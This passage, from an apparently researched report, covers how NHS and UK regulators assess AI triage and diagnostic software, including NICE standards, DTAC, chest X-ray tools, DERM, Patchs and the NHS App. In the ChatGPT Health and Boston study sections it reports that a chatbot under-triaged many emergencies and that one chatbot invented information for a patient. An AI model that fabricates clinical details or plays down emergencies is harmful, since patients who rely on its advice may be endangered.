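Two of the 21 standards go beyond the seller's own study. Standard 15 asks for evidence from UK practice, and for AI it suggests a trial in "silent mode". The hospital runs the software on its own patients' data without using the results in care, and staff later compare the results with the diagnoses. This can reveal, for example, that the software works badly with the local X-ray machines. However, it may take a while to collect enough cases for a precise estimate. If 1% of a hospital's chest X-rays come from people with lung cancer, 5,000 X-rays will include 50 cancers, and software that flags 45 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 79% to 96%.

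Standard 16 covers post-deployment monitoring. The company and the buyer agree on how to measure the product's performance over time, how to spot when it gets worse for particular groups of patients, and whom to tell. For AI products, the plan may also cover how often the company will update the algorithm.

NICE does not check whether products meet its evidence standards. In the user guide, it leaves that judgement to local clinicians and commissioners, and tells companies that meeting the standards is not NICE approval. It tells evaluators not to assume that a product with a device mark meets the standards. The framework is voluntary, so buyers can still choose a product that falls short. NICE expected to review the framework every year, but in May 2026 its website still listed August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, as the date of the last review.

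### The buyer's guide to AI

The second set of instructions came from NHSX, the unit then in charge of NHS technology policy. *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* (Joshi and Cushnan, 2020) gives buyers ten questions, the third of which is whether the product performs as the manufacturer claims.

Joshi and Cushnan's method starts with the product's intended use. The buyer checks that the company has chosen the right device class. If the device is Class I, the buyer also reads enough of the clinical evidence to be satisfied with the claims. The company should supply results on data not used to train the model, and the buyer compares them with the performance of the staff or product that the software would replace. The buyer can also ask for contacts at other hospitals that use it. Joshi and Cushnan also suggest testing the product on the organisation's own past data and then in a pilot.

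Joshi and Cushnan recommend one summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.90 means that the software scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 90% of the time. The AUC helps buyers compare products because it does not depend on the threshold. But a hospital has to choose a threshold, and that choice can change how many cases the product finds, as it did in Thailand's tuberculosis test. They also tell buyers to look at the threshold, though a buyer who remembers only the AUC will miss its effect.

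The larger difficulty, which Joshi and Cushnan acknowledged in the guide, is that checking a claim "requires relatively detailed technical knowledge of AI". They told organisations without this knowledge to email the NHS AI Lab, which would direct them to help. The guide is advice, so nobody collects the answers, and a buyer who skips the third question breaks no rule. It remains on the website of NHS England, which last edited the page in June 2025.

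### The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria

DTAC, launched in spring 2021, has had more practical force, because NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* tells companies they need to meet its standards if they want the NHS to use their technology. The supplier fills in a form and attaches documents covering five areas. Under the original scoring, a product passed or failed on clinical safety, data protection, technical security and interoperability (whether it can exchange data with other NHS systems), and received a score for usability and accessibility.

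Clinical safety is the area closest to accuracy, and the check there covers paperwork. It uses DCB 0129, the standard that NHS England applied to Babylon's safety documents in 2018, so the buyer's specialists can pass a product without trying it. The buyer must also write its own risk assessment under a companion standard, DCB 0160.

NHS England revised the form in February 2026 and told buyers to stop using the old one by 6 April. The new form has 25% fewer questions, according to the NHS Innovation Service's *Updated NHS England Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form and guidance*. Some of the cuts removed overlaps with medical device rules, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026). Suppliers no longer have to prove the same thing twice, but buyers depend more on the device rules, which let makers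 of Class I products certify their own products.

None of the DTAC's five areas covers whether the software's advice is right. The guidance for developers therefore goes too far with the word "effective" when it says that a buyer who sees a completed DTAC can feel assured of getting a "safe and effective technology". NHS England's *How DTAC works* tells buyers to put any further requirements in a separate request, so a buyer who wants accuracy data has to ask for it there.

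| | What the product must show | Who checks | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE framework | Studies of performance, a UK pilot, a monitoring plan | Local evaluators | The buyer may still buy |
| Buyer's guide | Results that support the company's claims | The buyer, with outside help if needed | The buyer may still buy |
| DTAC | Documents on safety, data and IT | The buyer's specialists | It misses the NHS baseline, though DTAC is not a legal requirement |

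### Chest X-rays: more research, and a national rollout

NICE also assesses some products itself. A full assessment takes about a year and ends in a national recommendation from an independent committee. For promising products with little evidence, NICE uses a faster route called early value assessment to decide whether the NHS can start using a product while researchers collect more data. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) reports that 23 published evaluations, or 85%, recommended early or routine access to at least one product.

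On 28 September 2023 NICE held back 14 software products that read chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer, concluding that all of them needed more research. When a GP sends a patient with, say, a lasting cough for an X-ray, a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer reads the image and refers the patient for a CT scan if it looks suspicious. The software marks suspicious areas and can move an X-ray up the queue, so the patient may get a scan sooner. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* now lists 13 products, because Red dot is no longer available in the UK.

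NICE considers only products with a device mark, so the software already had regulatory clearance. But evidence was still missing for the way hospitals would use it, alongside a clinician and on patients referred by GPs. As in breast screening, a company's sensitivity figure from stored images cannot provide that evidence.

Suppose GPs refer 10,000 people for X-rays and 100 of them have lung cancer. Radiologists working alone catch 77 of the cancers and send 500 healthy people for CT scans. With the software they catch 85 but send 900 healthy people. The hospital needs 408 more scans to find eight more cancers, or 51 for each. That may be worthwhile if the hospital has spare scanners. Otherwise, the extra scans lengthen the queue for everyone, including the 77 people whose cancer the radiologists would have caught anyway. To decide, NICE would need to know how the software changes the number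 of cancers found, the number of scans and the waiting time, compared with the same service without it.

NICE softened its wording during the assessment. In its consultation draft, it ruled out early routine use in the NHS and restricted the software to research. In the final version, it calls for more research but allows hospitals to obtain the software through "company, research or non-core NHS funding", so they don't pay for it from their ordinary budgets.

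In June 2023, three months before the guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care announced separate funding, a ring-fenced AI Diagnostic Fund of £21 million. NHS England used it to put AI tools for chest X-rays and chest CT scans into 66 hospital trusts, grouped in 12 regional imaging networks. The fund averaged £318,000 a trust.

The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. NICE describes the fund as a way to fill its evidence gaps, because the trusts would carry out "in-service evaluations" and a national team would pool their data. There was a reasonable case for buying first. A clinician would still read every X-ray, so the software could not clear a patient by itself. NICE also lacked evidence about working hospitals, which only hospitals using the software could produce. And if the software does find cancers earlier, waiting would have delayed some diagnoses.

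Buying a product produces evidence only if somebody plans the comparison in advance. If every hospital in a region starts using it at once, the only comparison is with earlier years, and waiting times and staffing change from year to year. Having the trusts start in random order would have given a fair comparison at little extra cost, since they could not all start on the same day. Buying first also makes a negative result harder to act on, because by then hospitals have signed contracts and reorganised their work around the product.

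### What happened in the 66 trusts

Researchers led by Angus Ramsay at University College London studied the early part of the rollout between March and September 2024 for *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025). They covered ten of the 12 networks and looked more closely at six trusts. They interviewed 51 people, including network teams, hospital staff and AI suppliers, observed 57 planning, governance and training sessions, and read the programme's documents.

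Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) reported that contracting took between four and ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, two years after the government announced the fund and 18 months after the contracts should have been in place, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients. Those trusts could not yet have contributed any evidence from use.

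Much of the delay came from the hospitals' circumstances. The software had to work with old IT systems that differed between hospitals, and each trust needed its own data protection and safety approvals. The project also needed time from radiologists and IT staff, who already had heavy workloads that the software was meant to ease. Some senior clinicians wanted to know who would be accountable if the AI missed a cancer, and the training did not fully address this.

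Choosing the products was hard for the reason Joshi and Cushnan gave in 2020. Suppliers sent large amounts of highly technical information, and the staff scoring it felt overwhelmed and could easily have missed important details. The researchers suggested a national shortlist of approved suppliers so that each network would not have to repeat the same checks. A shortlist would help most if it were based on a head-to-head test like the one in north-east London, because one based on documents would save time but leave the accuracy claims untested.

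Staff said several things had helped, including support from the national team, networks that shared expertise, and dedicated project managers. These first-hand accounts are good evidence about delays and workload, but they can't show whether the tools found more cancers, which the study did not set out to measure. The study also covered only six of the 66 trusts, and those willing to be observed by researchers may have been better organised than the rest.

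The full account, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, March 2026), is also a study of implementation. A second phase, under way since 2025, is following the tools into routine use under the protocol in *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)*. In two imaging networks, the government has also been piloting a shared platform through which hospitals could run several companies' products. The platform is meant to include a way to monitor the products in use, which hospitals buying separately would each have to build themselves.

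In July 2026, three years after the government announced the fund, NICE's recommendation on the X-ray software was still that it needed more research.

### DERM: approval on condition of evidence

NICE took a different approach to software that looks for skin cancer. GPs send patients with a suspicious mole or patch of skin to an urgent cancer clinic, and in many areas a dermatologist first examines photographs of it (teledermatology). DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses the photographs in the dermatologist's place. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes it as authorised to make skin cancer decisions without a clinician's oversight, so a patient whose lesion it classifies as harmless may never see a dermatologist.

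That is a riskier use than marking X-rays for a radiologist, yet DERM got the more favourable verdict. On 1 May 2025 NICE approved it for three years for adults on the urgent skin cancer pathway, while more evidence is collected. One difference was the evidence available at the start. NICE wrote, in a passage quoted by Skin Analytics, that comparative evidence "suggests" DERM "may" identify cancers about as accurately as teledermatology. The wording is cautious, and a company is likely to quote a favourable passage, but this evidence compares DERM with the service it would replace. NICE lacked that kind of evidence for the X-ray software. DERM is also a Class III device, so its maker could not certify it alone.

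NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows a teledermatology service to use DERM only if it is generating the evidence set out in a published plan, and only once the product has the necessary approvals, including DTAC. This makes DTAC one requirement alongside a test of performance, which is more sensible than using it as a substitute for one.

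NICE also wants a dermatologist to review patients with the two darkest skin types after DERM has assessed them, according to the company's founder, Neil Daly, in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*. The reviews protect a group for whom there is less evidence and provide more data on them. Daly adds that DERM is the only AI that NHS organisations can use autonomously and pay for from core funds. The X-ray products need outside or special funding.

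According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the evidence collected during use has to confirm that DERM is clinically effective and worth its cost. The hardest part will be counting the cancers DERM misses, because patients it clears do not normally have a biopsy. Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 lesions, of which 500 are cancers, and clears 4,000, including ten of the cancers. Its true sensitivity is 98%. A hospital that checks only the patients DERM referred will find 490 cancers and no misses, and could wrongly report a sensitivity of 100%. If dermatologists recheck one in ten of the cleared lesions, they will find about one missed cancer, which is too few to estimate the rate. A reliable count requires searching later hospital and cancer records for everyone DERM cleared.

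In March 2026, NICE updated the evidence generation plan and the guidance's description of the evidence needed, but left the conditional approval in place. Under NICE's usual terms for such approvals, the company confirms each year that data collection is on course, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if it is not. The three-year period ends in May 2028. A NICE committee will then reconsider the evidence and publish new guidance on whether the NHS should keep using DERM.

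## From 2022: language models, GP triage software and the NHS App

NICE lets hospitals use DERM only while its maker collects more evidence, but GP practices have been adopting triage software without any such condition. Since May 2020 most practices in England have offered online consultations, in which the patient fills in a form instead of phoning and the practice replies. Forms can arrive faster than staff read them, so a description of a possible heart attack may sit unread beneath a request for a sick note. Several companies sell software that flags the urgent forms. From late 2022 patients could also describe their symptoms to ChatGPT and similar chatbots before contacting a practice.

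### Patchs and what its sellers claim

About 1,000 English practices were using Patchs, an online consultation system, by March 2024, according to *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024), the analysis plan for a University of Manchester study. The system's optional AI Triage feature labels each request emergency, urgent or routine based on what the patient has written. Staff see the label and can change it. If the request looks like an emergency, the patient may also get a message advising them, for example, to go to A&E, and can then cancel the request.

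Around 200 of the 1,000 practices had switched on AI Triage. It is a Class I device, so its maker, Spectra Analytics, certified it without an outside assessment. Its stated purpose is to help patients and staff make decisions, without replacing human judgement.

The marketing puts more weight on saving work. OneAdvanced, the software company that now promotes Patchs, argues in *Beyond breaking point* that practices need more capacity at no extra cost and that this "means automation". The two aims conflict. The software saves staff little time if they read every form as carefully as before, but if they rely on the labels, the software is doing the triage, whatever its stated purpose.

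Other sellers stress safety. In September 2026 the triage software company Infermedica announced a partnership with GP Triage, which provides a platform that practices use to handle patients' requests. Bushen (2026), in *GP Triage and Infermedica partner to bring certified AI triage*, promised that practices could manage demand "more safely and efficiently". A certificate shows that a product has met a scheme's requirements, but it is a poor guide to accuracy, as the eye-screening test in north-east London showed.

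Researchers at Oxford and RAND Europe spoke to 20 clinicians, policy makers, company staff and other experts for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that it can be difficult for practices to judge how robust and consistent products such as Klinik and Patchs are "beyond advertising".

### Manchester's first study: does the software speed up care?

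In 2024 Spectra Analytics was satisfied with AI Triage and about to offer it to the remaining 800 or so practices. The Manchester researchers persuaded the company to stagger the offer, which gave them a comparison group. They planned to recruit at least 40 practices that had used Patchs without AI Triage for a year. The company would offer the feature to 20 of them immediately and to the other 20 a year later. Comparing both groups over the 12 months before and after the first offer would let the researchers separate the effect of the software from that of events such as a bad winter, which would slow down every practice.

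The main measure is delay, which patients and clinicians told the researchers mattered most. An emergency request counts as delayed if staff take more than 24 hours to complete it, and an urgent one if they take more than 48. Accuracy is a secondary measure, judged against the decisions of the practice's own staff because no agreed test exists for requests that patients write in their own words.

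In the practices with AI Triage, that standard favours the software because the researchers count a label as correct if staff leave it unchanged. Suppose 100 requests are truly urgent and the software flags 70 of them. Staff who trust the labels might correct 10 of the 30 misses and overlook the other 20, which would then count as correctly labelled. The study would record 70 hits and 10 misses, a sensitivity of 88% instead of the true 70%.

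The practices without AI Triage offer a fairer test, because the company will also run the software on their requests without showing staff the labels, much like the "silent mode" trial that NICE suggests. Suppose these staff recognise 90 of the 100 urgent requests. If their misses are unrelated to the software's, the software will have flagged about 63 of those 90, and the estimate will match the true 70%. Buyers should look for this comparison first when the results appear.

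The measure of delay has a similar weakness. In practices with AI Triage, a request counts as urgent if the software labels it urgent and staff do not object, whereas in the other practices only a staff decision counts. If 25 of 100 urgent requests are late, the rate is 25%. If the software also labels 50 mild requests as urgent, staff leave the labels alone, and five of those requests are late, the rate falls to 30 of 150, or 20%, although no seriously ill patient has had faster care. The researchers set out to detect an improvement of this size, five percentage points. They plan a further analysis that uses the software's labels to define urgency in both groups, which would remove this distortion.

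They also assume that patients who cancel a request after the software's advice go straight to another service. Some people whom NHS 111 sends to A&E don't go, so some of the patients who cancel may not go anywhere either. The plan includes an analysis that excludes patients who cancelled.

A finding of no benefit may not be conclusive either. If practices didn't differ, 2,928 urgent and emergency requests would be enough to detect a fall in delays from 25% to 20%, and three practices in each group could supply them. But when Brown and colleagues simulated the study with 20 practices in each group, the chance of detecting an improvement of that size was 72% if practices differed a little, 53% if they differed somewhat more and 21% under the largest variation they tried.

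### The supplier's part in the study

Spectra Analytics approaches the practices, supplies the anonymised data and knows which practices have AI Triage. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), the study's registry entry, explains that the university's researchers sort the practices into two coded groups. The company then chooses at random which group gets AI Triage and keeps the key until the analysis is complete. The university does the analysis, and this is a sensible way to stop its researchers from favouring one group. But the company's safety team investigates the most dangerous errors, emergencies that the software labelled routine, and the researchers review its findings. Babylon also used its own panel to decide which of David Watkins's complaints were genuine.

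The study's leader, Benjamin Brown, appears to have worked on the product. The plan's reference list credits two pages of the Patchs help centre to "Brown B.", and OneAdvanced mentions a "Ben" on the Patchs team who did early research for it at Manchester University. Researchers often study software they helped to create, and this team published a detailed analysis plan before it had results, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. But outsiders will probably be unable to check the data. The university does not expect to share them, because patients agreed to share their data only with the university.

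Random allocation only partly protects the comparison from bias, because practices in the later group can ask for AI Triage at any time and the main analysis will count practices that decline the offer in the comparison group. The practices counted as users will therefore be those willing to use it, which may also be better organised. Here too, the plan includes alternative analyses.

The study was due to end in April 2026. Its ISRCTN entry lists it as ongoing and contains no results.

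### A second study, of accuracy

Another Manchester project concerns the accuracy of AI triage. According to its registry entry, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces as *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care*, the NHS already uses AI for triage, but "we don't know how accurate it is" or whether it treats all patients fairly. TrialX dates its copy of the entry 13 May 2026, four and a half years after the MHRA registered AI Triage.

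The researchers will spend four years analysing anonymised Patchs data in four steps. According to Syfrah's entry for the study, they will begin with practices that do not use AI Triage, to learn how staff sort requests and what goes wrong. They then hope to develop better models, which practices would use in the last step. FindATrial's *Making AI triage more accurate for patients contacting their GP* gives an expected enrolment of 226,821 people.

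That sample is large enough to measure rare errors. If one person in 100 describes an emergency, the data will include about 2,270 emergencies, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within just over one percentage point. But if the staff's decisions are the reference standard and staff miss the same emergencies as the software, the estimate will be precise but too high. Because the same project will measure the product and try to improve it, the final test needs patients whose data were not used in the improvements.

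### The NHS App decision

In early July 2026, NHS England announced that it would speed up the rollout of an AI triage tool in the NHS App, when no results were listed from either Manchester study. Its announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, calls the first trial successful. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and every user of the app by April 2028. The money comes from £10 billion set aside for NHS technology over three years.

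The trial took place at one practice, Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership in Sussex, which has 23,000 patients across four sites. The only results in the announcement were a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone and steady patient satisfaction.

The tool asks about the patient's problem and adapts its next question to the answer. Accounts differ on what happens next. NHS England wrote that the tool either directs the patient to a service, such as a pharmacy or A&E, or gives clinicians information to help them prioritise. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* reports that the tool may ask for photos and writes a summary, which a clinician reviews before the practice phones or texts the patient.

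Whether a clinician checks the tool's output is important for safety. Suppose 2,000 users a year have an emergency and the tool under-triages 10% of them. If it sends patients to services by itself, 200 people get dangerous advice. If a clinician reads every summary first and catches three quarters of the mistakes, 50 people do. The review takes clinicians' time, so the safer design saves less work.

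### A shorter queue

The 29% figure shows that fewer people were waiting on the phone, but not whether those who used the app got the right advice. If a tool takes 29 of 100 callers online, 71 are left in the queue whether it sends all 29 to the right service or tells five with serious symptoms to look after themselves. A plain web form with no AI might have shortened the queue just as much.

The figure is weak even as a measure of demand. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* pointed out that NHS England did not publish how many patients used the tool, whether requests had just moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. The announcement also gives no accuracy figure, count of under-triage or over-triage, reference standard or comparison practice, and it does not name the supplier or the software version. *NHS App gets AI triage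 in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reported that health leaders questioned the evidence.

The new users may also differ from the old ones. Wealden Ridge describes itself as a rural practice, and the next 200,000 patients are in London. Results in the 2017 pilots varied considerably from place to place, although the pilots also used different products.

NHS England's argument for going ahead is mainly about access. Jim Mackey, its chief executive, said the tool would direct people to the best service first time, so that those who most need a GP could see one sooner. Pulse reported that NHS England had argued earlier in the year that the tool was necessary because "the money isn't there" to meet demand in other ways. Ragu Rajan, a GP at Wealden Ridge, said the tool had not replaced doctors' judgement but had "given us back the time to use it".

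This argument has some merit. A patient who cannot get through to the practice receives no triage, and neither does a caller who gives up on NHS 111. If the app reaches such people, it could make them safer even if it makes a fair number of errors. But NHS England would need to know who used it and what happened to them, and the trial's published results do not include that.

Three safeguards are on record. Patients can still contact their practice in the traditional ways, and clinicians review requests, according to HTN. In October 2025 the health minister Zubir Ahmed was also asked how the government would ensure that triage in the app was accurate. In his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), he promised strict clinical safety standards, "rigorous evaluations of health outcomes and operational impact", and monitoring after deployment. The phone queue is an operational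 result, and NHS England has not published anything on health outcomes.

The government also set the deadline before it had the evidence. Its 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025 promised the tool to all app users by April 2028, and three months later Ahmed was still describing what the tool would do "when developed". Fixing a national launch date before a trial starts makes it harder for the trial to stop a product, though the trial can still improve it.

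Patients may slow the rollout. In a survey by the Health Foundation, a charity that studies health policy, 49% of respondents were willing to use the feature, My NHS GP. Tim Horton of the Health Foundation told Pulse that the NHS must monitor who uses it. If patients who are unwilling keep phoning, practices will have to run both systems, and the app's users will be a self-selected group, as they were in 2017.

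### An evaluation that finishes after the rollout starts

Sara Shaw at Oxford and Sonja Marjanovic at RAND Europe lead an independent evaluation of AI triage, intended for the Department of Health and Social Care. It covers AI at the patient's first contact with the NHS, including the plans for the NHS App. The researchers will interview 25 to 30 patients, professionals and experts, watch six to eight practice staff use the software, and hold workshops with patients, clinicians, companies and officials.

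They will not measure any product's accuracy, and their main literature review leaves out papers that report only technical performance, such as sensitivity and specificity. This is reasonable for a nine-month study of how the software fits into general practice. The study may reveal problems that an accuracy test would miss, such as forms that time out before a disabled patient can finish them. But a favourable report would not be evidence that the software's advice is right.

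Between May and July 2026, Shaw and colleagues expanded their plan to include separate work on how to evaluate and monitor such tools. They will review 20 to 25 sources, interview 10 to 12 people and write a framework that local buyers could use. It will suggest what to measure and which results should lead a buyer to review, suspend or withdraw a tool.

| Date | Evaluation | NHS App tool |
|---|---|---|
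| May 2026 | Set-up complete | Sussex trial not yet announced as a success |
| July 2026 | Monitoring framework added to the plan | National rollout accelerated |
| End of November 2026 | Draft framework due to go to the department and NHS England | First-year phase under way |
| End of December 2026 | Final framework due | First-year phase under way |
| End of January 2027 | Evaluation due to end | First-year phase under way |
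| July 2027 | | More than 200,000 patients |
| April 2028 | | All app users |

The framework should arrive about halfway through the first phase and more than a year before the tool reaches everyone. That leaves time to use it, but the department and NHS England would still have to write national guidance based on it. To find out whether the tool gets urgent patients seen sooner, a practice needs to know how long they waited before the tool was introduced, which may be impossible to reconstruct later. The framework will be much more useful if the London practices are already recording data like this.

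### ChatGPT Health and its 960 answers

Patients can also get AI health advice without the NHS App. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026, and within weeks reported that about 40 million people a day were using it. As a consumer product, it does not need approval from an NHS commissioner, but people can decide whether to contact the NHS based on its advice.

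Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York tested it almost at once and published the results in Nature Medicine on 23 February. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how the team wrote 60 vignettes across 21 medical specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three doctors used the guidelines of 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. The researchers then ran every vignette under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race or gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance or transport.

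ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It did well on textbook cases such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, but badly on those where the danger was less obvious. In one asthma case, its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting. Its suicide alerts were also unreliable, appearing more consistently for lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

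The design has strengths. The doctors could refer to published guidelines, and changing one detail at a time can show whether a patient's race or a dismissive relative alters the advice. Unlike Babylon in 2018, the researchers were not testing their own product.

The 52% figure still needs caution because the 960 responses came from only 60 vignettes, each tested under 16 conditions. Suppose 15 of the vignettes were emergencies, which would give 240 responses to emergencies. Treating those responses as independent gives a 95% interval of 46% to 58%. But if the chatbot responds to the same case in much the same way under all 16 conditions, the test contains little more information than 15 cases would, and the interval could be as wide as 29% to 74%. Even the wider interval supports the conclusion that the tool missed many emergencies, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

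The under-triage rate also depends on the mix of emergencies tested. The same software would have had a lower rate on a set with more strokes and fewer subtle cases. Nobody knows how the 60 vignettes compare with what real users type, so the rate cannot be applied to the 40 million people who use the service each day.

A small British comparison shows how much the choice of cases can affect the result. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared general-purpose chatbots with NHS 111 online by running ten vignettes on three platforms in September 2025. Of the 30 results, 27 (90%) matched the reference standard, two were over-triage and one was under-triage. The cases, which included a stroke, sepsis and a sprained ankle, were closer to textbook presentations. With so few results, 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 74% to 97%.

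The tools differed in how many questions they asked. NHS 111 online identified three emergencies from its opening page and asked 8 to 22 questions about each of the other seven cases. ChatGPT asked one follow-up question in total, and Gemini, Google's chatbot, asked none. The vignettes had already supplied all the important details, but a patient might type only "bad stomach ache", and a chatbot that asked nothing further could not find out that she was pregnant.

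The Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health at a single point in time and plans to test later versions, children's care and languages other than English. Companies update such models often, so the 52% error rate applies to the version available in early 2026 and may not hold for later ones. The cases would have to be run again to show whether an update had fixed the fault. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved, said that independent evaluation should be "routine, not optional".

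### Ninety-eight patients in Boston

A study in The Lancet tried a chatbot on real patients. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment. The chatbot suggested possible diagnoses and sometimes next steps to discuss. A doctor monitored each conversation live and could stop it, and the patient's own doctor received the transcript.

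The chatbot's suggested diagnosis matched the eventual one in more than half of cases, and the right diagnosis was among its top three in 75%. No doctor had to stop a conversation. A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because the chatbot had frightened the patient by listing a possible cancer. The chatbot invented information in another conversation, and clinical information was added in five. In 44 cases, doctors read the transcript beforehand and filled in a questionnaire. They said the transcript had helped them prepare in 75% of these cases and might have changed their approach in more than half.

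These results are encouraging for a chatbot that gathers information for a doctor, but they are much weaker evidence about triage. People with an appointment several days away seldom have an emergency, so the chatbot had few chances to miss one. By the rule of three, 98 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a true safety-stop rate of about 3%. Every patient also went on to see a doctor, who could correct any mistakes.

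The researchers accepted this, writing that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the RCGP, made the same point about supervision and asked for larger, independent studies comparing such tools with current care before the NHS adopts them. Her remarks, as printed by Hits Radio, did not mention the NHS App, whose tool was by then on its way to 200,000 patients.

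Which of the two studies is more useful to the NHS depends on how the app's tool works. If a clinician reads every summary before the patient hears anything, the Boston clinic study is the closer match, although its doctors were watching live. If the tool sends some patients straight to a pharmacy or tells them to care for themselves, the errors found in the ChatGPT Health test are the ones to look for, even if the underlying model is different.

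### The National Commission's recommendations

The expert commission that the MHRA set up in September 2025 had to deal with all of these products at once. Its call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, received 761 responses. Of the respondents, 73% did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such a call tend to have a complaint or a product of their own, so the percentage does not measure general opinion. The commission also gathered views from more than 12,000 people, and in workshops with 78 members of the public, accuracy was the top priority.

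The commission's main proposal, in its report of 10 September 2026, is staged authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to British learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would go into use under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation only after it had performed safely in practice. This suits software whose accuracy in use nobody can establish beforehand. It would also reverse the order of events for a product like AI Triage, which was in about 200 practices before the Manchester researchers began to measure its effects.

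A staged rollout works only if somebody decides in advance what counts as a failure. The NHS App rollout goes from one practice to 200,000 patients and then to everyone, but NHS England has not published what results would stop it from moving to the next stage.

According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission said that many Class I AI products are on the market because their makers declared them low-risk, which leaves "limited understanding" of what they do for patients. It thought some of them might need oversight beyond self-registration before anyone uses them, and it asked for a clearer definition of a medical device. That definition could matter more than the class, because software that only directs people to suitable care may not count as a device at present. A triage tool could therefore fall outside both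 staged authorisation and the rules on monitoring.

The commission recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out the risk controls each side has promised, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once the software is running. For a GP practice, such a contract could specify who checks the requests that the software labelled routine, how often, and who tells other practices if the error rate rises. A government "readiness toolbox" would help providers judge whether they can take this on, since a small practice may have nobody to do the checking.

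The commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, with regular performance reports from manufacturers and fines for those that break the rules. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the point is sound, since suppliers update their models and patient populations change. Under the commission's proposals, the public could look up a product's safety information, including incidents. In 2021, by contrast, the MHRA refused to release its correspondence with doctors about Babylon.

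In the MHRA announcement, Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to put AI in place and monitor it at the scale now needed. She doubted that regulation would be the hardest part.

The recommendations will take time to reach practices. Even the draft device regulations already in progress would not take effect until June 2027. By then, the NHS App tool should be close to reaching its first 200,000 patients.

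## What a buyer needs in order to test a claim

A commissioner or GP practice could not learn from device rules, even strict ones, how a triage tool performs on its own patients. To find out, a buyer has to do some of the testing itself or share the work with other buyers, and the first step comes before any supplier submits a bid.

### The decision and the worst error

The buyer first writes down what decision the software will make, who will act on it and which error would do the most harm. If the tool tells people at home whether to call an ambulance, the worst error is a missed emergency. If it only sorts requests that a clinician will read within the hour, a missed emergency causes a shorter delay, and frequent false alarms may be the bigger problem because staff learn to ignore them.

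In spring 2020, staff on Yorkshire's ambulance line caught 95% of the callers with suspected Covid-19 who went on to die or need organ support, with a specificity of 17%. The region's 111 line caught 890 of 1,200 such callers, a sensitivity of 74%, with a specificity of 62%, according to *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*. The ambulance line's callers were sicker, so the figures do not show which service was better at triage. A seller could quote the 111 line's finding that 98.7% of the callers it judged non-urgent neither died nor needed organ support. A buyer that has already chosen sensitivity as its main measure can set that figure aside.

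The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provide standard wording that public bodies can attach to a contract. They require the supplier to test against measures and thresholds that the parties have defined in advance. The annex for accuracy contains only a heading and an instruction to describe the required levels. A usable entry might say, "The tool flags at least 90% of users whom a hospital admits as an emergency within 48 hours, and no more than 15% of other users." A product can fail this standard, but the four products in the 2017 NHS pilots had no standard to meet.

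### How many emergencies a test needs

The buyer next needs cases that the supplier has never seen, including enough emergencies to estimate how many the tool misses. Ordinary cases add nothing to that estimate.

A tool that misses none of 300 emergencies has a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence (the rule of three), because a tool that missed 1% would have just under a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300. To estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within three percentage points with the same confidence, the buyer needs about 384 emergencies (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03²). If 2% of users have an emergency, the buyer has to follow up an average of 50 triages to find each one.

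| What the buyer wants to establish | Emergencies | Followed-up triages |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1%, no misses allowed | 300 | 15,000 |
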